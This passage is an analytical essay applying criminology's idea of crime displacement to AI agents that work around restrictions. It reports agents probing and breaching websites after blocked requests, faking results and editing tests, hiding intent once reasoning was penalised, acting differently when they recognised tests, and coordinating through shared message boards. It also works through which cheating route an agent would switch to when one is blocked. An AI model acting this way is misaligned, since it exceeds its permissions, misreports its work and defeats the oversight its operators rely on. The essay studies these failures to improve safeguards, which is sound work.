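The largest experiment on displacement casts doubt on the favourable reviews. In 2016, the city of Bogotá and researchers randomly assigned 1,919 stretches of street, each running between two intersections, to receive extra police patrols, better services such as lighting and rubbish clearance, both or neither (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*). On 756 of the streets, police added 77 minutes of patrols a day to the usual 92. The changes lasted eight months.

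The researchers also followed nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres of those in the experiment. They grouped untreated streets by distance from the nearest treated one, so they could check for changes in crime nearby before choosing a comparison group. Police records can mislead if people report more crimes when they see more officers, so the researchers also surveyed about 24,000 residents.

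Crime fell only modestly on the treated streets, by an estimated 100 crimes in total, and seemed to rise on nearby streets. Citywide, crime increased by about 800 crimes, or 2 percent, on the best estimate, though the margin of error included no change. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), the published version, concludes that the two measures together cannot have cut total crime by more than about 2 percent.

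This is better evidence that the policy had little benefit than that crime moved. Taken literally, the estimates mean that about nine crimes appeared nearby for every one prevented, which displacement alone could hardly produce. Chance probably explains part of the rise. The patrols may also have been too brief to matter much, since even the treated streets had an officer for only about 12 percent of the day.

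The experiment shows how a small study could miss a large shift. The estimated rise was spread over so many streets that it came to roughly one extra crime per 90 streets in eight months. Blattman and colleagues point out that half of earlier studies of policing at crime hot spots had fewer than 30 treated places, and some checked for displacement only one or two blocks away. Of nine larger studies of this kind, three reported displacement and six reported diffusion.

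Property crime and violent crime also seemed to respond differently. Citywide, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a patrol still wants money and tries another street, while a person about to start a fight may calm down. If so, the same patrols could displace theft and prevent assaults.

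### What makes an offender switch

Blocked crime is more likely to move elsewhere when the alternatives closely match its choice-structuring properties, such as the skill it requires and the money it brings. Motorcycle theft and suicide by domestic gas both had properties that the obvious substitutes lacked, which may be why so few people switched.

In the formula for workarounds, an offender who loses his best option switches to the next best if it is worth more than V, the value of obeying the law. Suppose V is zero and the next best crime has a 40 percent chance of bringing a gain of 10. The effort is 3, and the expected loss and the weight of the rule are 1 each. The crime is worth 4 minus 5, or −1, so he gives up. For an offender who wants the money more and values the gain at 15, the same crime is worth 6 minus 5, or 1, so he switches.

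When the motive is stronger, blocking a crime can therefore displace it rather than prevent it, even if the alternatives are no easier. This fits the evidence on drug dealing, which provides a steady income. Lawrence Sherman's 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns, which Clarke and Weisburd cite, found that researchers had checked for displacement in ten of them and found it in four, all aimed at drug markets. Dealers on two Amsterdam streets used radios to warn one another about undercover officers, changed their hours and locations, and wore disguises. Drug traffickers in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased.

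The Jersey City result shows that even drug dealing does not always move. A dealer's regular customers need to know where to find him, and another corner may already belong to someone else. Both make other locations worse for him, even though he still wants to sell just as much.

An ordinary motive, such as wanting to get home, can be enough to move crime elsewhere. In an Indian experiment that Blattman and colleagues cite, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. They had already set out and needed only a different turning to get home.

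An offender also has to know that an alternative exists. Hesseling notes that people are more likely to switch to crimes they are familiar with. A wave of cheque fraud in Toronto and Quebec between 1978 and 1981 illustrates how such knowledge matters, although it began with a new opportunity rather than a blocked one. Banks had relaxed their rules for cashing cheques, and a few small teams, working independently, spotted the weakness at about the same time. Most of their members were already committing credit card fraud. Similar experience would help an offender find a substitute after a bank closed off his usual method.

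Clarke and Weisburd acknowledged that criminologists knew little about how offenders learn of new opportunities, whether by observing for themselves, hearing from associates or reading the news. How offenders learn affects how long diffusion lasts, because the first one to discover that most cameras are dummies may tell the others.

### Why displacement is easy to miss

Even a careful study would miss some displacement. A buffer zone captures only crime that moves nearby, so if a thief drives to another town, the thefts there may go unnoticed or add to the crime count in the control area. Offenders may also switch to several different kinds of crime. Clarke and Weisburd quote Ken Pease's example of burglars who turn variously to robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing. Each of those crimes would rise too little to stand out, so "even total displacement would be undetectable".

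Changes of method are even harder to detect, because police records classify offences by type and seldom describe exactly how they were committed. The switch to firearms was detectable in the London post office study because the records also included failed robberies. If a thief starts stealing keys in order to steal cars, the records may show only another vehicle theft.

Weisburd and Green argued in the 1990s that researchers had paid too little attention to these measurement problems. Diffusion can also distort results by reducing crime in a control area that is too close to the target. The scheme then seems less effective than it was, and researchers may conclude that a successful scheme failed.

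Partial displacement is especially hard to detect when crime counts are small. In the worked example, the target's fall from 100 crimes to 60 is unlikely to be chance. The buffer's rise from 50 to 60 could easily be chance, because if crimes occur independently at a steady rate, two successive counts of about 50 will differ by at least 10 roughly one time in three. A researcher could therefore be confident that the measure worked in the target area but unable to tell whether a quarter of the gain had moved to the buffer. If ten such buffers were combined, a rise from 500 to 600 would be about three times the typical chance variation.

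## Whether blocked AI workarounds move elsewhere

Criminologists often have data on too few crimes to tell whether a countermeasure moved some of them elsewhere. AI developers can test for this displacement more easily because they can run the same agent on the same tasks thousands of times, with and without a restriction, and record what it does. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend that developers account for displacement after every countermeasure.

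The forms of displacement in human crime have counterparts among AI agents. The examples in the table come from the 2026 incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid reviewed. In most of these examples, nobody can prove that the obstacle caused the behavior that followed.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | When ordinary requests for data failed, agents began probing the provider's website for weaknesses |
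| Target | After a firewall stopped a download from one government server, agents took the file from another |
| Time | An agent that had failed to register an account kept trying, by other means, until it succeeded |
| Offence | An agent that could not obtain some earnings figures made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart |
| Offender | New agents rebuilt the message board four days after OpenAI wiped the first one |
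| Visibility | When someone challenged an agent that was using fake identities, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless |

The last row is an addition to the usual six forms. Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence when offenders respond to the threat of punishment by changing how they offend rather than stopping, as the Amsterdam drug dealers did when they began wearing disguises.

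An AI offender is easier to replace than a human one. A new drug dealer has to learn the trade and find customers, but a second copy of a model starts with the same skills and habits as the first. Stopping one run therefore prevents little if other runs face the same goal conflict.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, calls this kind of displacement the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's page of that name describes a system that rates plan X above all others. Its designers add a penalty that they think covers everything like X. The system then chooses the next best plan, which may be X′, the plan most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

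When a safeguard blocks one workaround, the agent's next one tends to resemble it, because similar plans share whatever made the first attractive. Cornish and Clarke's idea of choice-structuring properties leads to much the same prediction about people who commit crimes. The two cases differ in how many close substitutes are available. When helmet laws in Germany made it hard to steal a motorcycle without a helmet, would-be thieves had few, but an agent that writes programs can fake a result in many ways.

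Suppose the more capable agent from the worked example has three ways to fake a passing result. Each has a gain of 10, an expected loss of 1 and a rule weight of 1, while permitted work earns nothing.

| Workaround | Chance of success | Effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Write a program that only prints the expected answers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Break into the grader | 0.3 | 2 | −1 |

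The agent edits the tests. If the developer locks the test file, the agent prints the answers instead and loses only 1.3. A penalty for editing the tests also makes the agent switch once the expected penalty is larger than 1.3, and making the penalty ten times larger has no further effect.

Blocking the first two workarounds would end the cheating, because the third is not worth trying. A single change that applies to all three would also end it. For example, the agent could have a permitted option worth 7 that it forfeits by cheating, or the weight of the rule against cheating in any form could increase by 7.

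This reasoning depends on the agent, or the training process, searching for alternatives. An agent that noticed one shortcut by chance may do the task as intended once that shortcut is blocked.

### What agents did after a failed request

Transluce, an independent research lab, found signs of displacement in the public records of urlquery.net, a free service that scans web addresses. AI agents had apparently sent tens of thousands of requests through the service to get around access restrictions. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which agents failed to retrieve data and then tried to exploit security weaknesses in the data provider's website, although their tasks did not appear to involve computer security.

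The first case, in late May 2026, involved the University of New Mexico's digital library. Two days later, agents sent 12 probes to Data USA, which publishes American government data. In June, a firewall stopped agents from downloading a dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Within minutes they probed the site, then took the same file from a pre-production server, which organisations use to test changes before publishing them. The file was public, so the agents got past a control but did not obtain anything secret.

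The records show which requests arrived and when. In the Australian case, the short interval is good evidence that the agents were responding to the firewall. The Data USA case is a less clear example of displacement because nobody had blocked the agents. Their probes followed a request they had worded incorrectly, although, as in the Australian case, they reacted to failure by trying something more aggressive.

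Cable and colleagues partly inferred who sent the requests and why. They used shared targets, tactics and timing to link the Australian and Data USA cases to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own, but they did not have the agents' reasoning. They found no evidence that any of the probes succeeded, but agents had also tried to register an account with the scanning service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) explains that an account would have let them keep their scans private, so the public records may be incomplete.

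At least one other attempt on a government site did reach non-public files. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that an OpenAI model accessed them in June on an Australian site for Medicare statistics. Officials said the site held no individual medical information.

In a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable and colleagues found more failed attempts. Agents sent over 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on one day in June, apparently to answer a question about school counsellors and bullying. One request contained a crude hacking attempt. Thirteen of 899 requests to Canada's national archives also did, although Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute those to OpenAI.

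Such counts suggest that hacking attempts were a small part of the traffic, but they do not show how often an agent turns to hacking after it fails, because one agent can send thousands of requests. Agents that met an error and gave up are also hard to identify in the records, so there is no group to compare with those that went further. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. This is a better starting point because it includes the number of runs needed to calculate a rate, but it does not yet show whether a restriction changed that rate.

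The Transluce records also suggest that agents may have learned to respond this way. In November 2025, agents seem to have used the scanning service only to look things up. By March they were using it to get around access limits, and by May they were probing websites. Cable and colleagues say this sequence is "consistent with, but does not prove" learning over one or more training runs. They are less sure that the November requests came from the same agents, and newer models or harder tasks could have produced the same trend. If training rewarded correct answers however agents obtained them, each blocked request would have given agents a chance to practise finding another route.

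### Penalties that moved the cheating

Training experiments can show displacement more clearly, because researchers control what they penalise and can count everything else. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game from the testbed in *Countdown-Code*. A model receives several numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each number once. It submits a short program containing its answer and another that tests the answer. The model earns full reward if the answer passes the test it wrote.

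The model can cheat in three main ways. It can replace the test with one that always passes, remove the part of the test that checks how each number is used, or swap the problem for an easier one. Ward and colleagues trained the model with a monitor that caught every case of the first method and none of the others. They could count all three because they ran a separate test that the model never saw.

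Without a penalty, Qwen3-8B learned to replace the test in most of its attempts. With a penalty for every case the monitor caught, it stopped doing so. But it removed the check on the numbers in about 26 percent of its attempts, up from 1.6 percent before this training began. A developer with only that monitor would have seen no cheating. The size of the penalty made little difference, as expected from the worked example.

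Total cheating still fell. If the untreated model replaced the test in more than 50 percent of attempts, at most about half of the reduction in test replacement was offset by other kinds of cheating. The estimate is rough because Ward and colleagues trained only three untreated copies, and two of them collapsed during training, solving far fewer honest versions of the problem than the original model.

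A simpler experiment shows that the substitute can be very similar to the blocked behaviour. A very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and received a small extra reward for using words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but missed "indeed". When Ward and colleagues penalised what the monitor detected, the model consistently answered with "indeed".

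Closing each loophole as it appears may not stop a model from looking for others. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) created 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes. A model proposed plans, and an AI simulator scored the results. After each round, the researchers added a rule to close each loophole that had worked, and any plan that broke a new rule received no reward.

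The researchers ran five of these systems for 100 rounds. Most reached their highest scores early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many of its later plans scored low and used the same underlying trick, adapted to the wording of the new rules, as in the simulations of credit card and drug patent rules. So some of the new loopholes scored lower than the ones they replaced, much as post office robbers got away with less money after the screens went up.

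Liu and colleagues also raised the penalties in the 32 historical systems to as much as 20 times their original size. Under heavier penalties, the model found its first successful loophole later, but it still found most of the known ones. However, the experiment kept giving the model a bonus for any plan that beat the best score so far, and AI models ran the simulations and judged the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when the reward for finding loopholes remains than of how quickly real regulations would fail.

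A penalty can also change what a model reveals. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning, and the models hid their intent and continued to misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid also report Anthropic's finding that grading the reasoning of one line of models in several training runs "substantially damaged" monitors' ability to use that reasoning.

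The idea of the nearest unblocked strategy explains why this happens. Cheating earns the reward and announcing it adds nothing, so if the penalty applies only to the announcement, the most similar unpenalised behaviour is to cheat without announcing it. A drug dealer puts on a disguise to avoid arrest, but training could produce the same pattern without any wish to hide, by strengthening the attempts that escaped the penalty. Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise treat the comparison with human offenders as an analogy, without claiming that the two share a cause.

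### When other kinds of cheating fall too

Displacement was limited in Thaman's (2026) *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tasks that agents can complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. Thaman tested 13 models and sorted their cheating into six categories, such as reading leaked answers, altering the scoring code and faking intermediate results. He then made the environment harder to exploit by restricting file access, verifying each step, checking submissions more strictly and varying the intermediate results.

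With all these changes in place, cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs. The success rate only went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so the changes did not make honest work noticeably harder. The most effective change cut cheating by 41.5 percent on its own, which means that not every agent that lost a shortcut found another.

In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, but it discovered a folder containing the answers and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the work honestly.

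The benchmark's 15-minute limit per task and the agents' lack of training in the stricter environment may have kept displacement low. Ward and colleagues' model, by contrast, could try the same game repeatedly and keep whatever worked. A restriction that causes little displacement when a developer introduces it may therefore cause more after further training. Thaman also warns that his automatic rules may miss new kinds of cheating, which could include some displaced cheating.

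Ward and colleagues found a way to prevent the displacement they had observed. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of parameters to the model. Training changes only the first set when the monitor catches the model cheating, and changes both sets otherwise. After training, the researchers delete the first set.

During training, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of its attempts. After the deletion, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the honest problems than it had originally. Deleting the same set without the sorting left cheating at about 22 percent.

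GRAFT worked partly because it did not block the model's first way of cheating. The monitor never reduced the reward, so the model had no incentive to look for methods the monitor would miss, and those methods never became common. The researchers then removed the habit of cheating rather than the opportunity. In their six small test environments, catching some forms of cheating was also enough to suppress others, though there the researchers also penalised the version of the model they intended to keep when it was caught cheating. The models were small and the tasks simple, so it is unclear whether GRAFT would work as well on an agent that runs for days.

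Other experiments suggest that cheating habits spread between tasks, so removing one habit could have wide benefits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to cheat on programming tests raised its rate of flattering users from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although the training did not reward flattery. Training a model to flatter users raised its rate of cheating on programming tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

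Detectors trained on one kind of cheating varied in how well they recognised another. A detector trained on either flattery or padded answers recognised the other fairly well, scoring about 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when detectors were either trained or tested on cheating in programming tests. The paper reports that its remedy carried over in the same pattern, so developers should expect more diffusion between similar kinds of cheating than between very different ones.

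Misconduct may also fall across many tests because the model has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model treats half of its test runs as tests and misbehaves in 2 percent of those, but in 20 percent of the runs it treats as real. Its overall rate is 11 percent. If training changes only the share of runs it recognises as tests, raising it to 90 percent, the overall rate falls to 3.8 percent, though the model still misbehaves in 20 percent of the runs it treats as real. These figures are invented, but Claude Opus 4 did blackmail far more often in runs it labelled real than in runs it labelled tests.

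Comparing only the runs that a model labels as real would not fully solve this problem. Training may change which runs the model labels as real, perhaps leaving only the most convincing ones, so the groups from before and after training would not match. A better check would use records of real work, or tests realistic enough that the trained and untrained models recognise them as tests equally often.

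### Measuring how much moved

A developer can measure displacement by comparing agents subject to a restriction with a control group. Suppose that reward hack A occurs in 100 of every 1,000 control runs but only 20 of every 1,000 restricted runs. A related hack, B, occurs in 30 control runs and 50 restricted ones. B has risen by 20 while A has fallen by 80, so a quarter of the gain moved:

share moved = (B restricted − B control) ÷ (A control − A restricted)

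This resembles the weighted displacement quotient for neighbourhoods, but here a positive result means displacement. As in crime studies, the answer depends on the control. In the table, A always falls from 100 to 20, and B occurs in 50 restricted runs.

| B in the control runs | Share moved | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | A quarter of the gain moved |
| 50 | 0% | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
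| 70 | −25% | Diffusion equal to a quarter of the gain |

For a restriction on a finished model, the control should be the same model with the same tasks, instructions, tools and time limit, but without the restriction. Random assignment would prevent one group from getting easier tasks. For a change in training, the control should be a second copy that starts from the same point and trains for just as long on the same tasks without the change. The model before training is a poor control, because ordinary training alone can make cheating more common.

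The developer also has to decide which hacks to count as B. Those most like A are a reasonable place to start, since an agent may turn to the nearest unblocked strategy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the rules, so that researchers can count each type separately. The solution file reliably helped the tested models win, but some of the bugs were hard to exploit. A planted hack that brings little reward is a poor test of displacement, because an agent has little reason to switch to it. People would still need to read a sample of runs to find hacks that nobody planted.

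An agent can use several hacks in one run. If the developer records only the most serious one, blocking it may make a second hack appear in the records for the first time, even though the agent would have used both anyway. Thaman avoids this problem by recording every category of cheating in a run as well as a main one.

If the restriction leads agents to hide what they do, the developer will also miss more of B in the restricted runs than in the control runs, and so underestimate the share moved. To avoid this, the developer can judge both sets of runs by the agents' actions and results, using a check that played no part in training. Harm matters as well as frequency. If each case of B does five times as much harm as a case of A, the 20 extra cases of B outweigh the 80 cases of A that the restriction prevented.

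Even 1,000 runs in each group leave considerable uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise in B from 30 to 50 cases is roughly 3 to 37 cases, so the share that moved could be anywhere from about 4 to 46 percent. With 10,000 runs per group and the same rates, that range would narrow to about 18 to 32 percent. If the measure is a change in training, the developer also needs to train several copies, because a single copy may discover hack B by luck. Testing that copy 10,000 times would measure its behavior precisely but wouldn't show what another copy would learn.

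### Blocking the route or changing the reason

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. Developers have to change what they reward if the score is flawed, and fix the environment if the score is reasonable but the environment contains a bug. The paper acknowledges that the two causes overlap, but the distinction helps to predict displacement. If the score is flawed, an agent can still gain after a bug is fixed by finding another way to get a high score.

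Displacement is therefore more likely when a measure blocks one route, the agent still pursues the result and a similar route remains open. Further training makes it even more likely, because the agent has more chances to find that route and is rewarded when it does. Displacement should also be more likely when the permitted work is harder, because the agent has more reason to look for a second shortcut after losing the first. When Thaman made honest solutions harder without adding opportunities to cheat, all 13 models cheated more, with o3's rate rising from 11.8 to 19.6 percent.

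Diffusion of benefits is more likely when a measure removes the reason for cheating or weakens a general habit. Repairing a broken task makes all the workarounds for that task less attractive, but it does nothing about other broken tasks. Changing a habit could affect more tasks. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model can go from exploiting one loophole to pursuing whatever most easily earns a high score from its evaluator. Training that reverses this tendency should reduce several kinds of cheating at once, but training against one visible form may leave it intact.

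Developers can train a model not to use a workaround and also block it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that developers noticed their models looking up published solutions to programming tasks instead of working out their own. They addressed the habit with training examples meant to improve the models' alignment, and removed later versions of the code from the task files so the models could not find solutions there. They then had another AI agent search the environments for remaining ways to cheat, closed the ones it found and repeated the search until it found none.

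One advantage of searching for loopholes before the model cheats is that the model never earns a reward for using the ones the search removes. But the searching agent may miss some loopholes, and the main model may find them as reinforcement learning makes it more capable. The developer would therefore have to repeat the search with a stronger agent as training continues.

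## How far AI agents resemble the offenders the method was built for

Situational crime prevention began with burglars, joyriders and vandals, who mostly have no right to be near what they steal or damage. An AI agent is more like a dishonest employee, because someone has given it accounts, tools and a task. Security researchers tried to extend the method to employees well before anyone needed it for AI agents.

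### The dishonest employee

A 1998 British audit report on computer fraud described a council worker who approved payments on fictitious invoices. The council had split access to the invoice system among its staff so that nobody could do this alone. But his colleagues left their computers unlocked, so he waited until the office was empty and used each machine in turn. Computers that locked themselves after a few idle minutes might have stopped him, but a better lock on the building would not have, since he was allowed to be there.

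Willison and Siponen proposed in 2009 that companies use the situational techniques against computer crime by their own staff. Padayachee sorted 19 recommended security practices under the method's headings in *A Framework of Opportunity-Reducing Techniques to Mitigate the Insider Threat* (2015). A strict password policy hardens a target, for example, and logging what employees do reduces their anonymity. All 19 practices fit, and Padayachee concluded that applying the method amounts to best practice. That conclusion is generous, because almost any sensible policy would fit under a heading as broad as "setting rules". The uneven spread of the practices is more informative, since six raised the effort and only two reduced the reward.

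Padayachee left the testing to future research, and little testing followed. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, found that the only studies to meet its quality standard were experiments with warning banners, which appear when someone tries to access a system. It described experimental research on deflecting cyber offenders as "still in its infancy".

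Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, similarly tried to apply personnel security, the field that deals with untrustworthy staff, to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They also concede that many established practices in the field have little evidence behind them. Most known insiders became harmful after they joined an organisation, so vetting before hiring would have missed them. That observation seems useful for AI, because an agent that passes every test before release may likewise cause trouble only when it meets an obstacle in a particular task.

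Developers are borrowing from situational crime prevention, which has good evidence behind it for car theft but very little for offences by people who already have authorized access.

### Which theories of crime fit

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 AI incidents, all publicly documented between February and September 2026, with 11 families of criminological theory. They rated a theory a "fit" if a first-hand source directly documented what the theory would lead one to look for, and "partial" if they had to infer it or found it only in controlled settings. They rated it a "breakdown" if it relied on an assumption the incidents contradicted. The table gives their ratings for some of the theories.

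| Theory | Central idea | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Routine activity and situational prevention | Crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian | Fits |
| Strain | People who cannot reach a goal legitimately find another way | Partial |
| Rational choice | Offenders roughly weigh benefits against costs | Partial |
| Social control | Bonds to family, school and work hold people back | Breaks down |
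| Self-control | Offenders are impulsive and think in the short term | Does not transfer |

Opportunity theories succeed largely because they rely on few assumptions about the offender's mind. Routine activity theory takes the supply of likely offenders as given and focuses on who was in a position to stop them. Later versions identify three such roles: a handler restrains the offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager runs the setting. All three failed in the Hugging Face attack. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, Hugging Face's security software detected the intrusion but did not alert anyone on call, and OpenAI's internal software service let requests out to the internet.

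Organisations hold the controls that fit the incidents well. Social control theory, despite its name, is about affection and commitment, and Lemieux and Abouzeid found almost nothing in an agent that corresponds to these.

Rational choice fits only in part because the agents compared options and changed tactics but bore none of the costs themselves.

Self-control theory would predict quick, easy offenses, but the agents in these incidents worked for many hours or even days. Lemieux and Abouzeid call this a limit on the theory's scope rather than a refutation, since the theory was only about people. The contrast may also partly reflect which incidents become public. An agent that cheats immediately on a short programming exercise, as many did in *ImpossibleBench*, never reaches an outside company, so nobody has to disclose it.

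Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge this problem. They could study only departures that someone noticed and published, and they had no cases in which agents faced similar conditions and nothing happened. Unguarded services might be just as common in uneventful runs as in the incidents. Their ratings therefore measure resemblance and do not test what caused the incidents. Technical explanations such as reward hacking account for many of the same incidents at least as well.

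### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

One of the incidents was reported with a count of uneventful runs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. These actions were spread unevenly across the models.

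| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero for the other five does not rule out a true rate of several percent. Even if the rate were between 6 and 7 percent, 44 runs would produce no cases about one time in twenty.

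In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This is a large goal conflict of the kind described earlier, and AISI thinks it plausible that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgression. But some agents also went beyond the scope when they had the correct instructions, so fixing the mistake would not have prevented all the transgressions. We would need to compare how often agents transgressed in runs with and without the mistake to find out how much it contributed.

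No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. An opportunity theorist would expect this, because the agents already had open internet access and little reason to force their way past a restriction.

Applying the overall rate of 8 percent to ordinary use would be a mistake, because the challenge was hard, the filters were off, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The runs were also not independent, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents picked up what it had left behind.

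### Persistence

Many situational techniques depend on people getting tired, bored or nervous, which agents need not do. For example, OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour on a sandbox that earlier models had left alone. OpenAI reports that agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort were mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. AISI also lists persistence among the causes of its incident.

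The agents may have persisted partly because they were told to. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) says AISI's instructions to the agents included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". A blog comment is a weak source, but the instruction would be ordinary. People who build agents generally want them to keep going because hard tasks require persistence.

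Some human offenders are determined too. New York's graffiti writers kept cutting through fences for years. But a developer can limit how long an agent keeps trying. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of starting a workaround in each hour it works. The chance that it starts one is about 4 percent over two hours and about 50 percent over 34 hours, the length of the longest of Anthropic's four incidents. In practice, the hourly chance probably rises as an agent runs out of permitted ideas, which would make the last hours the most dangerous and a time limit more valuable.

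A time limit can cut off legitimate work, since some difficult tasks take 34 hours. A developer could instead require a person to review the run before it continues past a certain point, a control that householders don't have over burglars.

### Many copies and many attempts

If a workaround becomes worthwhile to an agent in one run in 1,000, this will happen about 100 times in 100,000 runs. Rare offences also add up in a large city, but a developer needs a larger reduction to count a safeguard as a success. Immobilisers cut car theft in the Netherlands by 40 percent, which is an excellent result in crime prevention. The same reduction here would leave about 60 runs, any of which might involve an attack on an outside company.

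Detecting rare misbehavior also takes many test runs. If an agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs, a test of 122 runs has an 89 percent chance of finding no misbehavior. A developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. A test of a few hundred runs can therefore reveal frequent misbehavior but can't establish that misbehavior is rare enough.

The figure of 100 is an average, and copies of a model may depart from it together. If a broken grader leads a tenth of the agents to use a workaround in one of 100 batches of 100,000 runs, and nothing goes wrong in the other 99, the average is still 100 crossings per batch. But the developer would probably see none for a long time and then 10,000 at once. People in a city also react to shared conditions, but they vary more than copies of a model because they did not all have the same upbringing.

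This sameness can help the developer. Older cars in Britain remained exposed to theft for years after steering locks were introduced, but a developer can give every new run of an agent a repaired tool or narrower permissions on the same day, leaving no older, easier targets. The advantage is smaller when other companies run the model on their own machines.

### Shared discoveries

During AISI's runs, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other things it had created, and later agents found and used them. The number of agents that would think of a workaround unaided may therefore be a poor guide to how many will use it.

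Suppose only one run in 100,000 would discover a certain workaround without help. If agents cannot communicate, 100,000 runs will use it once on average. If the discovery comes halfway through, and a tenth of the remaining 50,000 agents read about and copy it, about 5,000 will use it. Blocking communication between runs could then prevent far more harm than making each agent somewhat less inventive.

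Human offenders also share methods. Amsterdam's drug dealers warned one another by radio, and someone who learned to defeat a car's electronics turned that knowledge into a product. But offenders have reasons to be careful about sharing, because an accomplice may inform on them and a rival may take their customers. The agents in the Hugging Face attack risked less by sharing. OpenAI reports that they divided the work, with some looking for weaknesses and others for passwords, and that some stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether.

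Criminologists call the places where offenders meet convergence settings, and Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to OpenAI's improvised message board. The usual remedy would be to manage the place better, for instance by giving each run its own storage. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it suspects that others generalised from this and began to collaborate when they were supposed to work alone. Removing team training would make agents less useful, so it may be easier to change where agents can meet than to change their tendency to collaborate.

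Sharing does not always make things worse. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent expressed discomfort in its reasoning and declined to invent new ways for models to be misaligned. Later agents that shared a notebook with it also declined. The usual measurements looked normal, and staff noticed only after three days. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Others just got in the way. For example, one flooded a queue that its peers needed and ignored their requests to pause.

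It is hard to tell how much of this is transmission. Copies of one model might reach the same refusal, or the same exploit, because they are in the same situation. Separating the two explanations would require comparison runs with no shared notebook or board, and logs of what each agent read before it acted.

### What caused the hundredfold drop

OpenAI found that its ChatGPT setup reduced crossings a hundredfold, at least in a test. The setup consists of a system prompt, which contains the product's standing instructions, and a harness, which is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools.

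Each part could work through several of the five aims. The instructions might remove an excuse by stating what is not allowed. The harness might make misconduct harder by offering fewer tools, or it might give the agent an easier way to stop. The model might also simply behave better when it seems to be talking to a customer. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that testing these changes together cannot validate any single technique.

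A developer could find out by testing the parts separately. The table uses invented rates to illustrate two explanations that both produce a hundredfold drop.

| Setup | If each part cuts the rate tenfold | If only the prompt matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Product prompt only | 2% | 0.2% |
| Product harness only | 2% | 20% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's published comparison covers only the first and last rows, which are identical in the two cases. The middle rows matter to anyone who wants to copy the result. If the prompt produces the whole effect, another company could get the benefit by copying a page of text, but would have to make sure that the agent still follows it many hours into a run. If the harness produces half the effect, copying the text alone would leave the rate ten times higher than expected.

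New York's Transit Authority also changed several things at once in its 1980s campaign against graffiti, and it could not rerun the campaign with only the cleaning. OpenAI can repeat its test, so it can avoid this uncertainty.

A second result concerns the risk of detection. OpenAI reports that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring methods, and a monitor may do much better on an incident its makers have already studied than on a new one.

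### The case against containing an adversary

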